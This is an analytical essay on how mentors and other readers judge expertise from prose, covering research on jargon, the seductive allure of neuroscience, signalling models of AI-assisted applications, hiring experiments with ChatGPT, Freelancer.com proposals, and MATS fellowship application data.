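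Unlike a teacher, who knows the answer, the readers described by the cognitive scientist Sperber (2010) in *The Guru Effect* judge an obscure text to be profound because they have failed to grasp it. Obscurity normally counts as a flaw. Sperber explains the exception by readers' trust in an intellectual authority, and thinks that admiration can grow out of proportion once many people are involved. *Runaway Authority*, an essay on Substack, quotes his account of how this happens. A solitary reader who works through many difficult passages may come to admire the author more, or may grow wary. Readers who meet other admirers take those people's trust as a sign that their own interpretation fails to do the text justice, and some of them go on to persuade others to admire the author.

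This applies mainly to established figures, since a newcomer has no disciples. It could still matter for newcomers in two ways, though both are guesses. LessWrong displays each post's vote total, so a reader baffled by a popular post can see that others valued it. And a newcomer who uses a respected researcher's vocabulary may inherit some of readers' trust in that researcher.

### Why empty jargon can satisfy a reader

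Psychologists have also run experiments. The most useful for understanding the empty sentence about corrigibility are in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025), which reports nine studies with 6,698 people. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. One explanation was only that crushing the candy can result in light, which is circular. Another version added colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" without explaining anything more.

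The extra jargon raised readers' satisfaction by 0.68 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. When jargon replaced plain words, keeping the length the same, satisfaction still rose by 0.40 points, even though readers rated the explanation 0.48 points less comprehensible. For complete explanations, which went through each step from static electricity to visible light, adding jargon did not raise satisfaction, and replacing plain words with it lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points.

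Cruz and Lombrozo think that lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation when the words are plain, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. Made-up words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms. The effect shrank once people had tried to answer a follow-up question about the explanation. This account may also reconcile the result with Oppenheimer's. His personal statements presumably had some content, which the long words only obscured, whereas a technical term can hide a gap in a proposal's reasoning.

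### Whether experts fall for it

Those readers were laypeople, unlike mentors. In 2008, Weisberg and co-authors published the best-known experiment that included experts. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment and reports an attempt to repeat it. Participants read about psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which merely repeats the finding. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

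The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course gave to bad explanations. It didn't raise the ratings that 48 neuroscience experts gave to bad explanations, and they rated good explanations lower when they contained it. The students were learning the vocabulary and it still impressed them, which may also be true of many people who vote on forum posts, although 22 is a very small sample.

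Later results are mixed. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the sentence about the brain lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. But when Väth and colleagues used all 18 of the original findings in an online experiment with 430 people, adding neuroscience again raised ratings among less expert participants, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. They also cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found a mild effect among laypeople.

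However, in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments on a broader version of the effect, in which the irrelevant jargon comes from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. They found no effect, using materials similar and sometimes identical to those in the original study. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought and may be changing over time.

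It is also unclear how much the neuroscience effect depends on difficult words. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that neuroscience made explanations more satisfying regardless of their length. According to a review, *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, their follow-up work showed that the effect didn't depend on neuroscientific jargon either. Mentioning the brain may have been enough. The equivalent in alignment might be a proposal that mentions a prestigious subject such as decision theory without using it.

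There is better evidence that experts resist irrelevant neuroscience than that they recognise empty explanations. In the online experiment, good explanations averaged only 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, and Väth and colleagues found no evidence that experts separated the two better than anyone else. Some experienced academics rated a circular explanation 2 or 3. Hopkins and co-authors had earlier found a much wider gap among experts, who averaged 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for circular ones, so it is not settled how well experts tell them apart.

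Mathematics can impress readers in the same way. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two real abstracts from 0 to 100. He added a sentence to one of them announcing a mathematical model, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

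| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read between 10 and 100. So reading a lot of research seems to offer little protection. Training in the relevant technique may offer much more, although Eriksson notes that he didn't test this explanation directly. He also had to rely on participants to report their own degrees, and paid them 50 cents for about five minutes' work.

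Conceptual alignment draws on both philosophy and mathematics, so a mentor trained in one must sometimes judge a proposal written in the language of the other. A researcher who has worked on corrigibility would probably catch the mistake about the 500 tests, but the same researcher reading about an unfamiliar branch of mathematics is closer to the position of Eriksson's social scientists. Expertise may also protect less in alignment than in neuroscience, because alignment has fewer established facts to check a claim against.

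### Vague statements in ordinary words

Vocabulary can sound deep without being technical. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked 279 Canadian undergraduates to rate the profundity of statements such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which websites had generated by putting buzzwords together at random. On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the average rating was 2.6, and 27 per cent of the students gave the statements an average rating above 3.

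In another study, 114 online workers rated these statements together with vague tweets by Deepak Chopra, a writer on alternative medicine. The average rating was 2.72, not far below the 3.05 they gave to motivational quotations with a real meaning. Plain statements, such as one saying that newborn babies need constant attention, averaged 1.44. Participants who did better on a test of common reasoning errors rated the nonsense lower, but did not clearly rate the motivational quotations lower too. They were apparently telling the two apart, not just harder to impress.

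These are weak grounds for predicting what a mentor would do. Pennycook and colleagues tested no experts. They also told participants that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked them to think about what each might mean, which encourages a generous reading. Most alignment researchers would presumably reject a sentence about wholeness at once. They might be slower to reject a sentence from the polished paragraph on corrigibility, "openness to correction flows from an understanding of its own fallibility", because it is about their own subject and might mean something.

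### How MATS applicants ordered AI risks

MATS measured how closely newcomers matched the community's views without using any prose. Its summer 2026 application asked people to put AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports an AUC of 0.646 for using this score to predict which of 2,199 applicants were ranked by at least one stream. Streams ranked 3.8 per cent of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth, 5.3, 8.4 and 10.5 per cent in the next three fifths, and 15.1 per cent in the highest.

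Applicants also ticked categories of earlier involvement in AI safety, such as research programs or structured courses. The number of ticks had an AUC of 0.525, hardly better than chance. The commentary describes this as a count of programs, but according to the method note it counts categories, so it can't distinguish one research program from three. Years of involvement predicted slightly better, with an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 applicants whose answers MATS could use.

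MATS says that most of the risk score's effect arises before applications reach the streams, but its own numbers give this only limited support. Among the 791 empirical applicants who did reach the streams, the AUC was still 0.612. That is a modest drop, and 0.612 is just inside the 95 per cent interval around the higher figure (0.607 to 0.688). The risk score does overlap with what MATS already measures. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the risk score to the composite score raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, a gain that could be due to chance.

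These results could mean that the score captures understanding. To rank the risks as experienced researchers do, an applicant needs to know what each one is and how people have argued about its likelihood and severity. Someone who had never thought about the risks would do worse.

The score may equally reflect agreement. An applicant who has learned which risks the community ranks highest, but couldn't say why, scores as well as one who has followed the arguments, while someone who has followed them and rejects them loses points. The ranking would then be a password in Yudkowsky's sense. MATS might not regard this as a defect, because it introduced the question partly to find people working on AI safety "for the right reasons", and a mentor can reasonably prefer a fellow who shares the mentor's priorities.

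The data don't settle which of these readings is right. The tick count performed poorly, which is slight evidence against the idea that streams simply reward insiders, but the count is very crude. MATS could learn more by asking applicants to defend their orderings and having someone mark the reasons without seeing the reference. If many low scorers gave good reasons, the score would largely be measuring agreement with the reference. Mentor evaluations for this cohort weren't yet available, so nobody knew whether high scorers made better fellows. MATS recommends keeping the score but not trusting it blindly. MATS gives no separate result for Theory applicants, whose most valuable contribution might be a good argument that the reference ordering is wrong.

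### What jargon is good for, and its cost to outsiders

Jargon is fair evidence that a newcomer has at least had contact with the field's literature and is less likely to spend a summer rediscovering it. It also saves time for both the newcomer and the evaluator. The clumsy passage about the off switch described the indifference proposal without naming it. Had its writer known the name, they could have looked up Armstrong's own version. Shulman, a communication researcher who has run many experiments on the drawbacks of jargon, accepts that it is appropriate with scientific audiences, according to Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*.

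Newcomers deserve a little credit for using a term, mostly for having done the reading, and much more for applying it correctly to a new case. A reader who knows the term can usually see the difference in one sentence.

A stronger preference for community vocabulary disadvantages people who haven't learned it yet. Shulman's team gave 650 adults three paragraphs on scientific topics. Half the adults read versions with jargon, and the rest read versions without it. We Rep STEM, a science outreach website, reports her conclusion that specialised words signal to readers that they don't belong, and that explaining the terms doesn't help. Her participants were members of the public with no strong reason to persist, so would-be researchers are probably harder to put off. The experiment also didn't test how experts treat someone who writes without jargon.

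Suppose an economist writes to a mentor about an employee who prepares the accounts his employer will use to decide whether to dismiss him. This is close to the shutdown problem, but the letter doesn't use the words "corrigibility" or "shutdown". The mentor has to translate it before judging it, and in two minutes may conclude, often correctly, that the economist hasn't done the reading. It is hard to say how often a good idea is lost this way, because people who skip a post or an application seldom record why.

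The translation can be worth the effort even when the problem turns out to be familiar. The five conditions draw attention to the system's goals and what it builds, whereas an economist would be more likely to ask who else could prepare the accounts.

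## What AI writing does to the link between prose and ability

An economist who has an idea about the shutdown problem but doesn't know the field's vocabulary can now ask a language model to put the idea into the right terms. Someone with no idea can get an equally well-written paragraph on corrigibility from the same model. AI therefore makes it easier to judge the economist, but also easier to overrate the other applicant. Economists who study hiring have worked out when AI writing helps or hurts readers overall, and have measured the result for cover letters, start-up pitches and freelancers' proposals. No comparable measurement seems to exist for conceptual research.

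### Why a costly application can reveal ability

In 1973 the economist Spence explained how employers can learn about ability from something of no use to them in itself, such as a diploma. It has to be easier for able people to get than for others, by enough that only the able find it worth having. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, make the general point that how much an action reveals depends on how much harder it is for some types of worker than for others.

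Suppose a fellowship place is worth 30 hours of work to any applicant (the numbers here are made up). A specific, well-argued proposal takes an able applicant 20 hours and a weaker one 40. Only the able applicant writes one, so a mentor can infer ability from the proposal even without checking the argument. Now suppose a language model cuts the time to 2 hours for the able applicant and 2.5 for the weaker one. Both write a proposal, so the mentor learns nothing about ability from receiving one. To keep the weaker applicant out, the mentor would have to ask for twelve times as much, which would take that applicant 30 hours and the able one 24, four more than before AI.

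Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, derives this result formally for applicants of two ability levels. AI saves more effort for weaker applicants than for abler ones, so a slightly better letter no longer identifies the abler applicant. Writing a much better letter can take more effort than AI saved. If the extra effort isn't worthwhile, both types may send the same letter. Vaccari also finds that an AI company can profit from improving its tool for weaker applicants, because abler ones then buy more help to stay ahead.

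*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) presents a related model in which people buy AI output and pass it off as their own. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able people work harder than they did before it existed. As the price falls towards zero, effort disappears and nobody gains from being recognised as able. Work also builds skill in this model, so people who buy their output learn less. A newcomer who has an AI write every proposal probably gets less practice at arguing.

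MATS can't raise its requirements very far in this way, because there is a limit to how good an answer of a few hundred words can be. Able and weak applicants will more likely send similar answers. Vaccari's applicants can also stand out through evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. He assumes that able applicants have a bigger advantage in producing such evidence than in writing. A long enough trial separates able applicants from weak ones by itself.

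### When a reader gains from AI and when a reader loses

AI doesn't have to help the weaker applicant most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, leave this open in their model, where the quality of an application is a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is how much AI improves an applicant's text, and noise is everything else, such as luck. Readers know that applicants can use AI but not how much it helped each of them. All applicants in the model choose the same effort, because an extra unit of effort is equally hard for everyone and brings the same reward. Differences between applications therefore come only from expertise, boost and noise.

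A reader who sees the application makes the best possible guess about the applicant's expertise. The average squared error of these guesses is

average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between the quality of the application and the expertise of its author. If ρ is 1, the reader makes no mistakes. If ρ is 0, the reader may as well assume that every applicant is average.

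To see what AI does to the error, let expertise, boost and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the variance of quality is 2, half of it from expertise, so ρ² = 0.5. With AI, the result depends on c, the covariance of boost and expertise, which is positive if AI helps able applicants more and negative if it helps weak ones more. The covariance of quality and expertise is now 1 + c, and the variance of quality is 3 + 2c, so

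ρ² = (1 + c)² / (3 + 2c)

| c | What AI does for applicants | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | Makes up for exactly what each applicant lacks | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | Helps weak applicants more | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0 | Helps some more than others, regardless of ability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.37 | Helps able applicants somewhat more | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | Helps able applicants much more | 0.70 | 0.30 |

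Without AI, an applicant whose expertise is one unit above average submits an application that is, on average, 2 points better than that of an applicant one unit below average. With c = −0.5, the gap shrinks to 1 point, which noise easily hides. With c = 0.8, it grows to 3.6 points, and the reader can tell the two applicants apart more easily than before AI.

With c = 0 the gap is still 2 points, but the reader's error rises from 0.50 to 0.67 because some applicants pay for a better model or have had more practice with it, and the reader can't distinguish this advantage from expertise. AI can therefore make the reader's judgments less accurate even when it doesn't favour weak applicants. It reduces the reader's error only if able applicants gain noticeably more from it than weak ones do, with c above about 0.37.

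What mentors can learn from applications written with AI depends on whether the remaining differences between them still reflect ability. If AI improved every application by the same amount, the better ones would still come from the same people, and the reader would lose nothing. So the common complaint that every application now sounds good is not enough to show that mentors are learning less from them.

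Cowgill and colleagues also prove that a covariance far enough below zero would help the reader, because the worst applicants would then send the best applications. They think this is unlikely in practice, and it is impossible in the example, where c cannot go below −1.

### Pitches written with and without ChatGPT

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments run in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators from an online panel. Each writer had worked in one field but not another, such as data science but not management consulting, and wrote pitches for both, first alone and then with ChatGPT. The evaluators had experience hiring or investing in the field they judged. Each read eight pitches, knowing which ones were written with ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that the writer had worked in that field.

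Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4 to 9 per cent, but the size of the increase depends a lot on the measure. The plain average of the squared errors hardly changed (the paper's counts give 0.304 without ChatGPT and 0.307 with it), and the difference could easily be chance. The 4 per cent is a rise in the evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9 per cent comes from taking the logarithm of each error, which gives more weight to changes among small errors. Evaluators mostly became less sure with ChatGPT. The share of estimates that were nearly right fell from 22 to 19 per cent, and the share that were badly wrong also fell, from 17 to 16 per cent.

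The evaluators were not very accurate to begin with. From the paper's counts, the AUC for telling experts from non-experts works out at about 0.54 over all the pitches, barely better than chance. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. The pitches were short and their writers earned about $12 an hour, so applicants who badly want a place may well reveal more. Still, the experiment shows that a short text can be a poor guide to expertise even when a human wrote all of it.

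The evaluators rated pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher, 2.91 against 2.83 out of five, but on average they did not think the writers were more likely to be experts. They were also willing to pay about 6 per cent more for further information, such as a background check.

Cowgill and colleagues estimate the covariance of boost and expertise at −0.012 (p = 0.072), which is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more. But the covariance differed greatly between writers from English-speaking countries (−0.034) and writers from other countries (+0.056), and both values were clearly different from zero. These estimates are on a different scale from the worked example, so they can't be used in its formula. As the model predicts for a positive covariance, evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when ChatGPT had helped. This result was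 statistically significant for the logarithm of the error but not for the evaluators' uncertainty.

The suggested explanation is that people who have worked in a field know its English terms, so they can direct and correct ChatGPT even if their general English is weak, while non-experts with weak English can do neither. If the same holds in alignment, banning AI assistance could make it harder for mentors to recognise good applicants who write in a second language. However, the model predicted that ChatGPT would improve these writers' pitches more than other people's, and it improved them less.

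### Proposals on Freelancer.com

The evaluators in those experiments had nothing at stake. Freelancer.com is a real market where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on the site and 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely proposals fitted the job, asking it, for example, whether the writer had clearly read the details.

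Before ChatGPT came out, increasing tailoring by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67 (bids ranged from $30 to $250). By the spring and summer of 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth $14.85, or 42 per cent less. Tailoring also varied more by then, so the value of each point on the tailoring scale had fallen further, by almost two thirds.

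Before ChatGPT, employers were right to care about tailoring. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one, and those who sent tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT's release, tailoring no longer predicted the rating. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals, and among proposals written with it, those that took longer were less tailored.

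In the ChatGPT experiments, the pitches became somewhat more alike and their ratings grew closer together. On Freelancer.com, the proposals' scores spread out instead. Employers could still see that one proposal was more tailored than another, but the difference no longer had much to do with who would do the job well. Applications per job also roughly doubled, from 29 to 63. A mentor who receives twice as many applications has half as long for each one and will probably rely more on first impressions.

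Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signals, so that employers saw only bids and facts such as reputation and country. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Both the simulation and the estimates of ability rely on a model of how freelancers and employers behave. The simulation assumes AI destroys all the information in proposals, but employers in the actual market still placed some value on tailoring in 2024. Part of the effect comes from price competition, since more able freelancers tended to need higher pay and lost jobs to cheaper rivals. Fellowship applicants don't bid for their stipends, so the pattern of mistakes would be different if a fellowship lost its written signals.

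The correlation between tailoring and ability before ChatGPT was 0.55 by the same estimates, so ρ² was about 0.3. Proposals were fairly informative about ability, even though freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on each one on average, including reading the job post.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked at other jobs on the same site over eight months around the introduction of the AI tool. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between proposal and job post. The link between tailoring and callbacks, meaning that the employer contacts the freelancer for a private conversation, fell by 51 per cent. The link with job offers fell by 79 per cent. Freelancers had used the tool for only 17 per cent of proposals, but employers couldn't see which ones, so proposals written without it lost value too. (Some freelancers may also have been using GPT-4,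 which came out a month before the tool.)

The freelancers who had written the least tailored proposals gained most from the tool, and the best writers gained about 27 per cent less. The apparent negative c concerns skill at writing proposals, since Cui and colleagues did not measure how well these freelancers did the jobs. Using the tool raised the chance of a callback by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 7 per cent, but that estimate is uncertain and the advantage faded after two months.

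Most freelancers sent the AI's draft with little or no change. When the same freelancer spent longer than usual editing a draft, an offer was more likely. One standard deviation more editing time went with an increase of 0.31 percentage points, about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted proposals. People may edit more when they already suit the job, so editing may not have caused the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that AI-assisted proposals differ in how much thought went into them, and that employers can partly tell.

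### Cover letters from Dutch students

A job proposal on Freelancer.com is mostly about the task, whereas a fellowship application also has to explain what the applicant wants to do and why. The cover letters in a Dutch experiment are closer to a fellowship application. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht each write to one of four large companies in spring 2024. One group could use ChatGPT 3.5 and the other could not. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

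ChatGPT improved applicants' letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most. But recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the applicants. Recruiters cared mainly about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter, and ChatGPT improved neither. It improved generic parts such as the introduction and conclusion. Students repeatedly asked it for help with the passage on motivation, with little success. It cut grammatical errors by 39 per cent but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews.

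In a fellowship application, the argument would correspond to the passage on motivation. If a mentor reads mainly for the argument and AI improves only the framing, AI assistance should matter little. The second assumption was plausible for ChatGPT 3.5 but is much less so for current models, which can produce a competent argument on request.

In a follow-up, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which letters came from students with access to ChatGPT. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues told recruiters which letters were AI-assisted, ratings did not change overall, but recruiters rated the best unaided letters higher and were more likely to invite those applicants to an interview. Strong writers are therefore worse off when readers can't tell who wrote without help.

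### Complex prose in research papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) comes closer to research writing. It covers 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. The team estimated from the words in each abstract whether a language model had helped write it. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and checked whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

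More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern held in all three preprint archives, which together cover most of the natural and social sciences. Promotional language showed the same reversal, as did reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR in 2024. Unlike publication, those scores don't depend on how long a paper has had to find a publisher.

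The result for papers written without AI doesn't contradict Oppenheimer's finding that long words lower a reader's opinion. Kusumegi and colleagues compared papers with different content, and complicated research may need more complicated prose.

They conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research, but say their data don't establish what causes the pattern. Researchers chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Perhaps careful authors simplified the model's ornate sentences while careless ones left them in. The complexity of an AI-assisted paper would then indicate how little its author had edited it, which would fit the Freelancer.com results on editing.

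The test uses only abstracts, so it can't detect AI help with the rest of a paper, and it almost certainly misses authors who edited the AI's text heavily. The team trained it on GPT-3.5's writing, and the papers all date from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Newer models may write differently, so a reader who learned in 2024 to distrust ornate prose could now be looking for the wrong thing.

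Other studies of AI-assisted papers have mixed results. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) finds that these papers get lower ratings on average in peer review, and that AI-assisted reviews give higher ratings. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, August 2026), a study of 69,209 health informatics articles, is more favourable. The AI-assisted articles kept more closely to their topics and cited more work from a wider range of subjects. More of their first authors worked in countries where English isn't the main language. The AI-assisted articles did not attract fewer citations than other articles in their first two years.

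Feng and colleagues say that none of this proves better science, and that a long list of references may be superficial. Their results are compatible with those in *Science*. They studied articles that a journal had already accepted, so their sample left out most of the weakest AI-assisted manuscripts. They also compared AI-assisted articles with others on average, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues asked whether fancier prose is a sign of better work within each group. AI-assisted papers could be as good as others on average even if the style of a particular paper is a poor guide to its quality.

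### What would have to hold for conceptual applications

AI can weaken the link between prose and ability in conceptual applications only if that link already existed. The link was considerable on Freelancer.com and slight in the ChatGPT experiments, and conceptual research could resemble either. Writing is a large part of the job, so a good application should reveal more about a philosopher than about a programmer. But MATS's small writing test for policy and governance applicants hardly predicted who would be ranked. No published figures relate the prose of Theory applicants to the quality of their later research.

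AI would also have to help weak applicants more than able ones, or at least as much. A language model can supply the vocabulary, structure and standard objections that a weak applicant lacks, so c could well be negative. But an able applicant can get more out of the same model. Suppose both applicants ask it for a solution to the shutdown problem and it proposes indifference to the off switch. The able applicant may notice the flaw in that proposal and ask for something better, while the weak one submits it. c then depends partly on who reads the applications and what they are looking for. A reader who knows the literature would see the difference, making c positive for that reader, but the two applications might look equally good to someone who judges mainly by style.

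Better models could change c in either direction. All the hiring studies used data from 2023 and 2024, when a model could improve a proposal but usually needed a person to supply the substance. The formula reflects this by adding the boost to the applicant's own expertise. If a model writes the entire application and everyone uses an equally good one, expertise drops out of the sum and the reader learns nothing, as in the table's c = −1 row. Whether the model also supplied the idea then matters more than who wrote the sentences.

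The mentor must also want the ability that AI replaces. Cowgill and colleagues model employers who value expertise and not skill with AI, but they note that employers may look for other qualities if AI replaces part of that expertise. A MATS fellow will probably use AI for research every day, so an AI-assisted proposal gives a MATS mentor a partial sample of the work. An applicant who rejected the model's first answer has shown a useful skill.

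The damage is greatest when the writing decides the outcome. A mentor can correct a wrong impression in an interview, but only for applicants who get that far. At MATS, an able applicant whose answers look like everyone else's could be rejected at the AI screening, and no interview would reveal the mistake.

### Credentials as a substitute for prose

Readers who trust prose less have to rely on something else. Cui and colleagues found that on Freelancer.com, the link between a freelancer's review score and callbacks grew by about 5 per cent after the AI tool arrived, though the link between review score and job offers did not grow. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors may also pay more attention to authors' reputations and universities. In alignment, mentors might give more weight to a well-known university, a previous fellowship or a recommendation from someone they know. Newcomers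 have few of these, and a philosopher or economist from outside the field may have none that a mentor recognises.

Qian and Yu show that relying on credentials can be the right response. In their model, applicants differ in research ability, which the employer can't see, and in how easily they can make an application look good. As applicants differ more in how easily they can do this, a strong application increasingly shows only that its author is good at producing applications. Beyond some point, the employer can't gain much from reading applications under any scoring rule, and the best policy approaches selection on credentials alone. Qian and Yu also account for the time applicants spend. If the essays barely affect who gets in, everyone would be better off without them.

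Before that point, they recommend two routes. The employer admits people with strong credentials directly, without an essay. People whose credentials fall just short can choose to submit an essay, which must meet a high standard. The second route fills only a few places, but in the model it provides nearly all the benefit still available from essays. For a fellowship, this would reverse the usual order, since the essay would matter most for applicants with an unimpressive CV.

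The argument depends on the assumption that, among people with equal credentials, skill at producing applications is unrelated to ability at the job. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a CV with AI need not reflect how well they operate. The assumption is more doubtful for conceptual researchers, because judging whether an AI-written paragraph makes sense is close to what they would do as fellows. If the two skills are correlated, applications keep more of their value than Qian and Yu's model implies, at least for a mentor with the time and knowledge to check the arguments in them.

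## Whose ideas are in an AI-assisted text

A mentor who finds a good argument in an AI-assisted application still has to work out what the applicant contributed to it. The following invented sentence is a tidied version of the clumsy passage about the off switch.

> An agent that is indifferent to its off switch has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to make sure the machines it builds can be shut down.

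Six different ways of using a language model can produce the same sentence. The applicant may have written the clumsy passage and asked the model to correct the English, or dictated the thought and had the model transcribe it. The point may have been at the bottom of a page of notes until the model moved it to the top. The applicant may have proposed indifference as a solution, and the model may have raised the machines as an objection. Or the applicant may have asked for a little-known problem in alignment and put the answer into their own words, or asked for something clever about corrigibility and pasted in the reply.

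### What a reader can credit to the applicant

| What the model did | What the applicant probably contributed | What the page no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the language | The idea, the argument and its order | How well the applicant writes English |
| Transcribed and cleaned up dictation | The idea and most of the argument | Who filled the gaps in the reasoning |
| Restructured the text | The separate points | Whether the applicant knew which point mattered most |
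| Supplied objections | The central idea, and the decision to keep the objections | Whether the applicant can find faults in their own ideas |
| Supplied the central idea | The choice of that idea, and perhaps the explanation | Whether the applicant can come up with ideas |
| Wrote the whole text | The request, and the decision to submit the result | Nearly everything a mentor wants to know |

Even light help can change the content. LessWrong's moderators warn in their March 2026 announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, that AI editing often rephrases claims, adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that alter the meaning, and that authors tend not to notice. For example, a model that changed "it won't do the work" in the clumsy passage to "it may not prioritise the work" would replace a theorem with a vague worry.

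Dictation has a similar problem. In a comment on the announcement, one user said they had dictated two thirds of a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and noticed no loss of quality. They later decided that the cleaned-up text was useless to anyone else and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation for leaving out too much of the explanation.

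LessWrong's rule on AI-assisted text is about who worded it. An argument that someone gets from a model and writes up unaided counts as human text, but someone's own argument doesn't if a model substantially rewrites it. This suits a forum that wants its users to mean what they write. A mentor looking for people who can think of arguments would worry more about an applicant who puts a model's argument in their own words.

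Even honest applicants may not remember what the model did when asked. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences, and a week later had to say where each had come from. Compared with when they had done both alone, their odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95 per cent lower when the chatbot had helped with only the idea, and 86 per cent lower when it had helped with only the sentence. For someone who would otherwise be right 95 per cent of the time, a 95 per cent drop in the odds would mean being right about half the time.

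Participants also overestimated their accuracy. But they had to remember 40 ideas of one to three keywords each, and people presumably remember more about a proposal they worked on for weeks. The result is a reason to ask applicants to keep notes on their AI use as they go, and to treat a wrong answer as a possible memory lapse.

### The MATS research-taste test

For the summer 2026 cohort, many of MATS's empirical streams tested applicants' research taste, meaning their judgement of which problems and methods are worth pursuing, by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 applicants who took the test. MATS placed most of them in four tiers and labelled 24 as "Cheated" for misusing AI tools.

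| Group | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.38 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.17 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.89 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.62 | 6 (12%) |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.24 | 3 (12%) |

The flagged applicants scored as well as the top tier, so the score alone can't distinguish someone with good research taste from someone with a good model. The test still predicted who was ranked about as well as the composite score did for the same people (AUC 0.634 versus 0.624). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test apparently picked up something that the composite missed. For the flagged applicants, it presumably measured mostly the model.

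Streams ranked three of the 24 flagged applicants. At the top tier's rate, they would have ranked about 11. MATS concludes that streams discounted the score when there was evidence of misuse. That is plausible, but the flagged applications may also have been weaker in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

With 24 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between this group and the top tier, but it could explain the smaller gap with test-takers in general. Streams ranked 27 per cent of the people who weren't flagged, and at that rate they would have ranked six or seven of the 24. Some people who used AI may also have gone unflagged, and those who used it well are probably in the top tier, raising its average.

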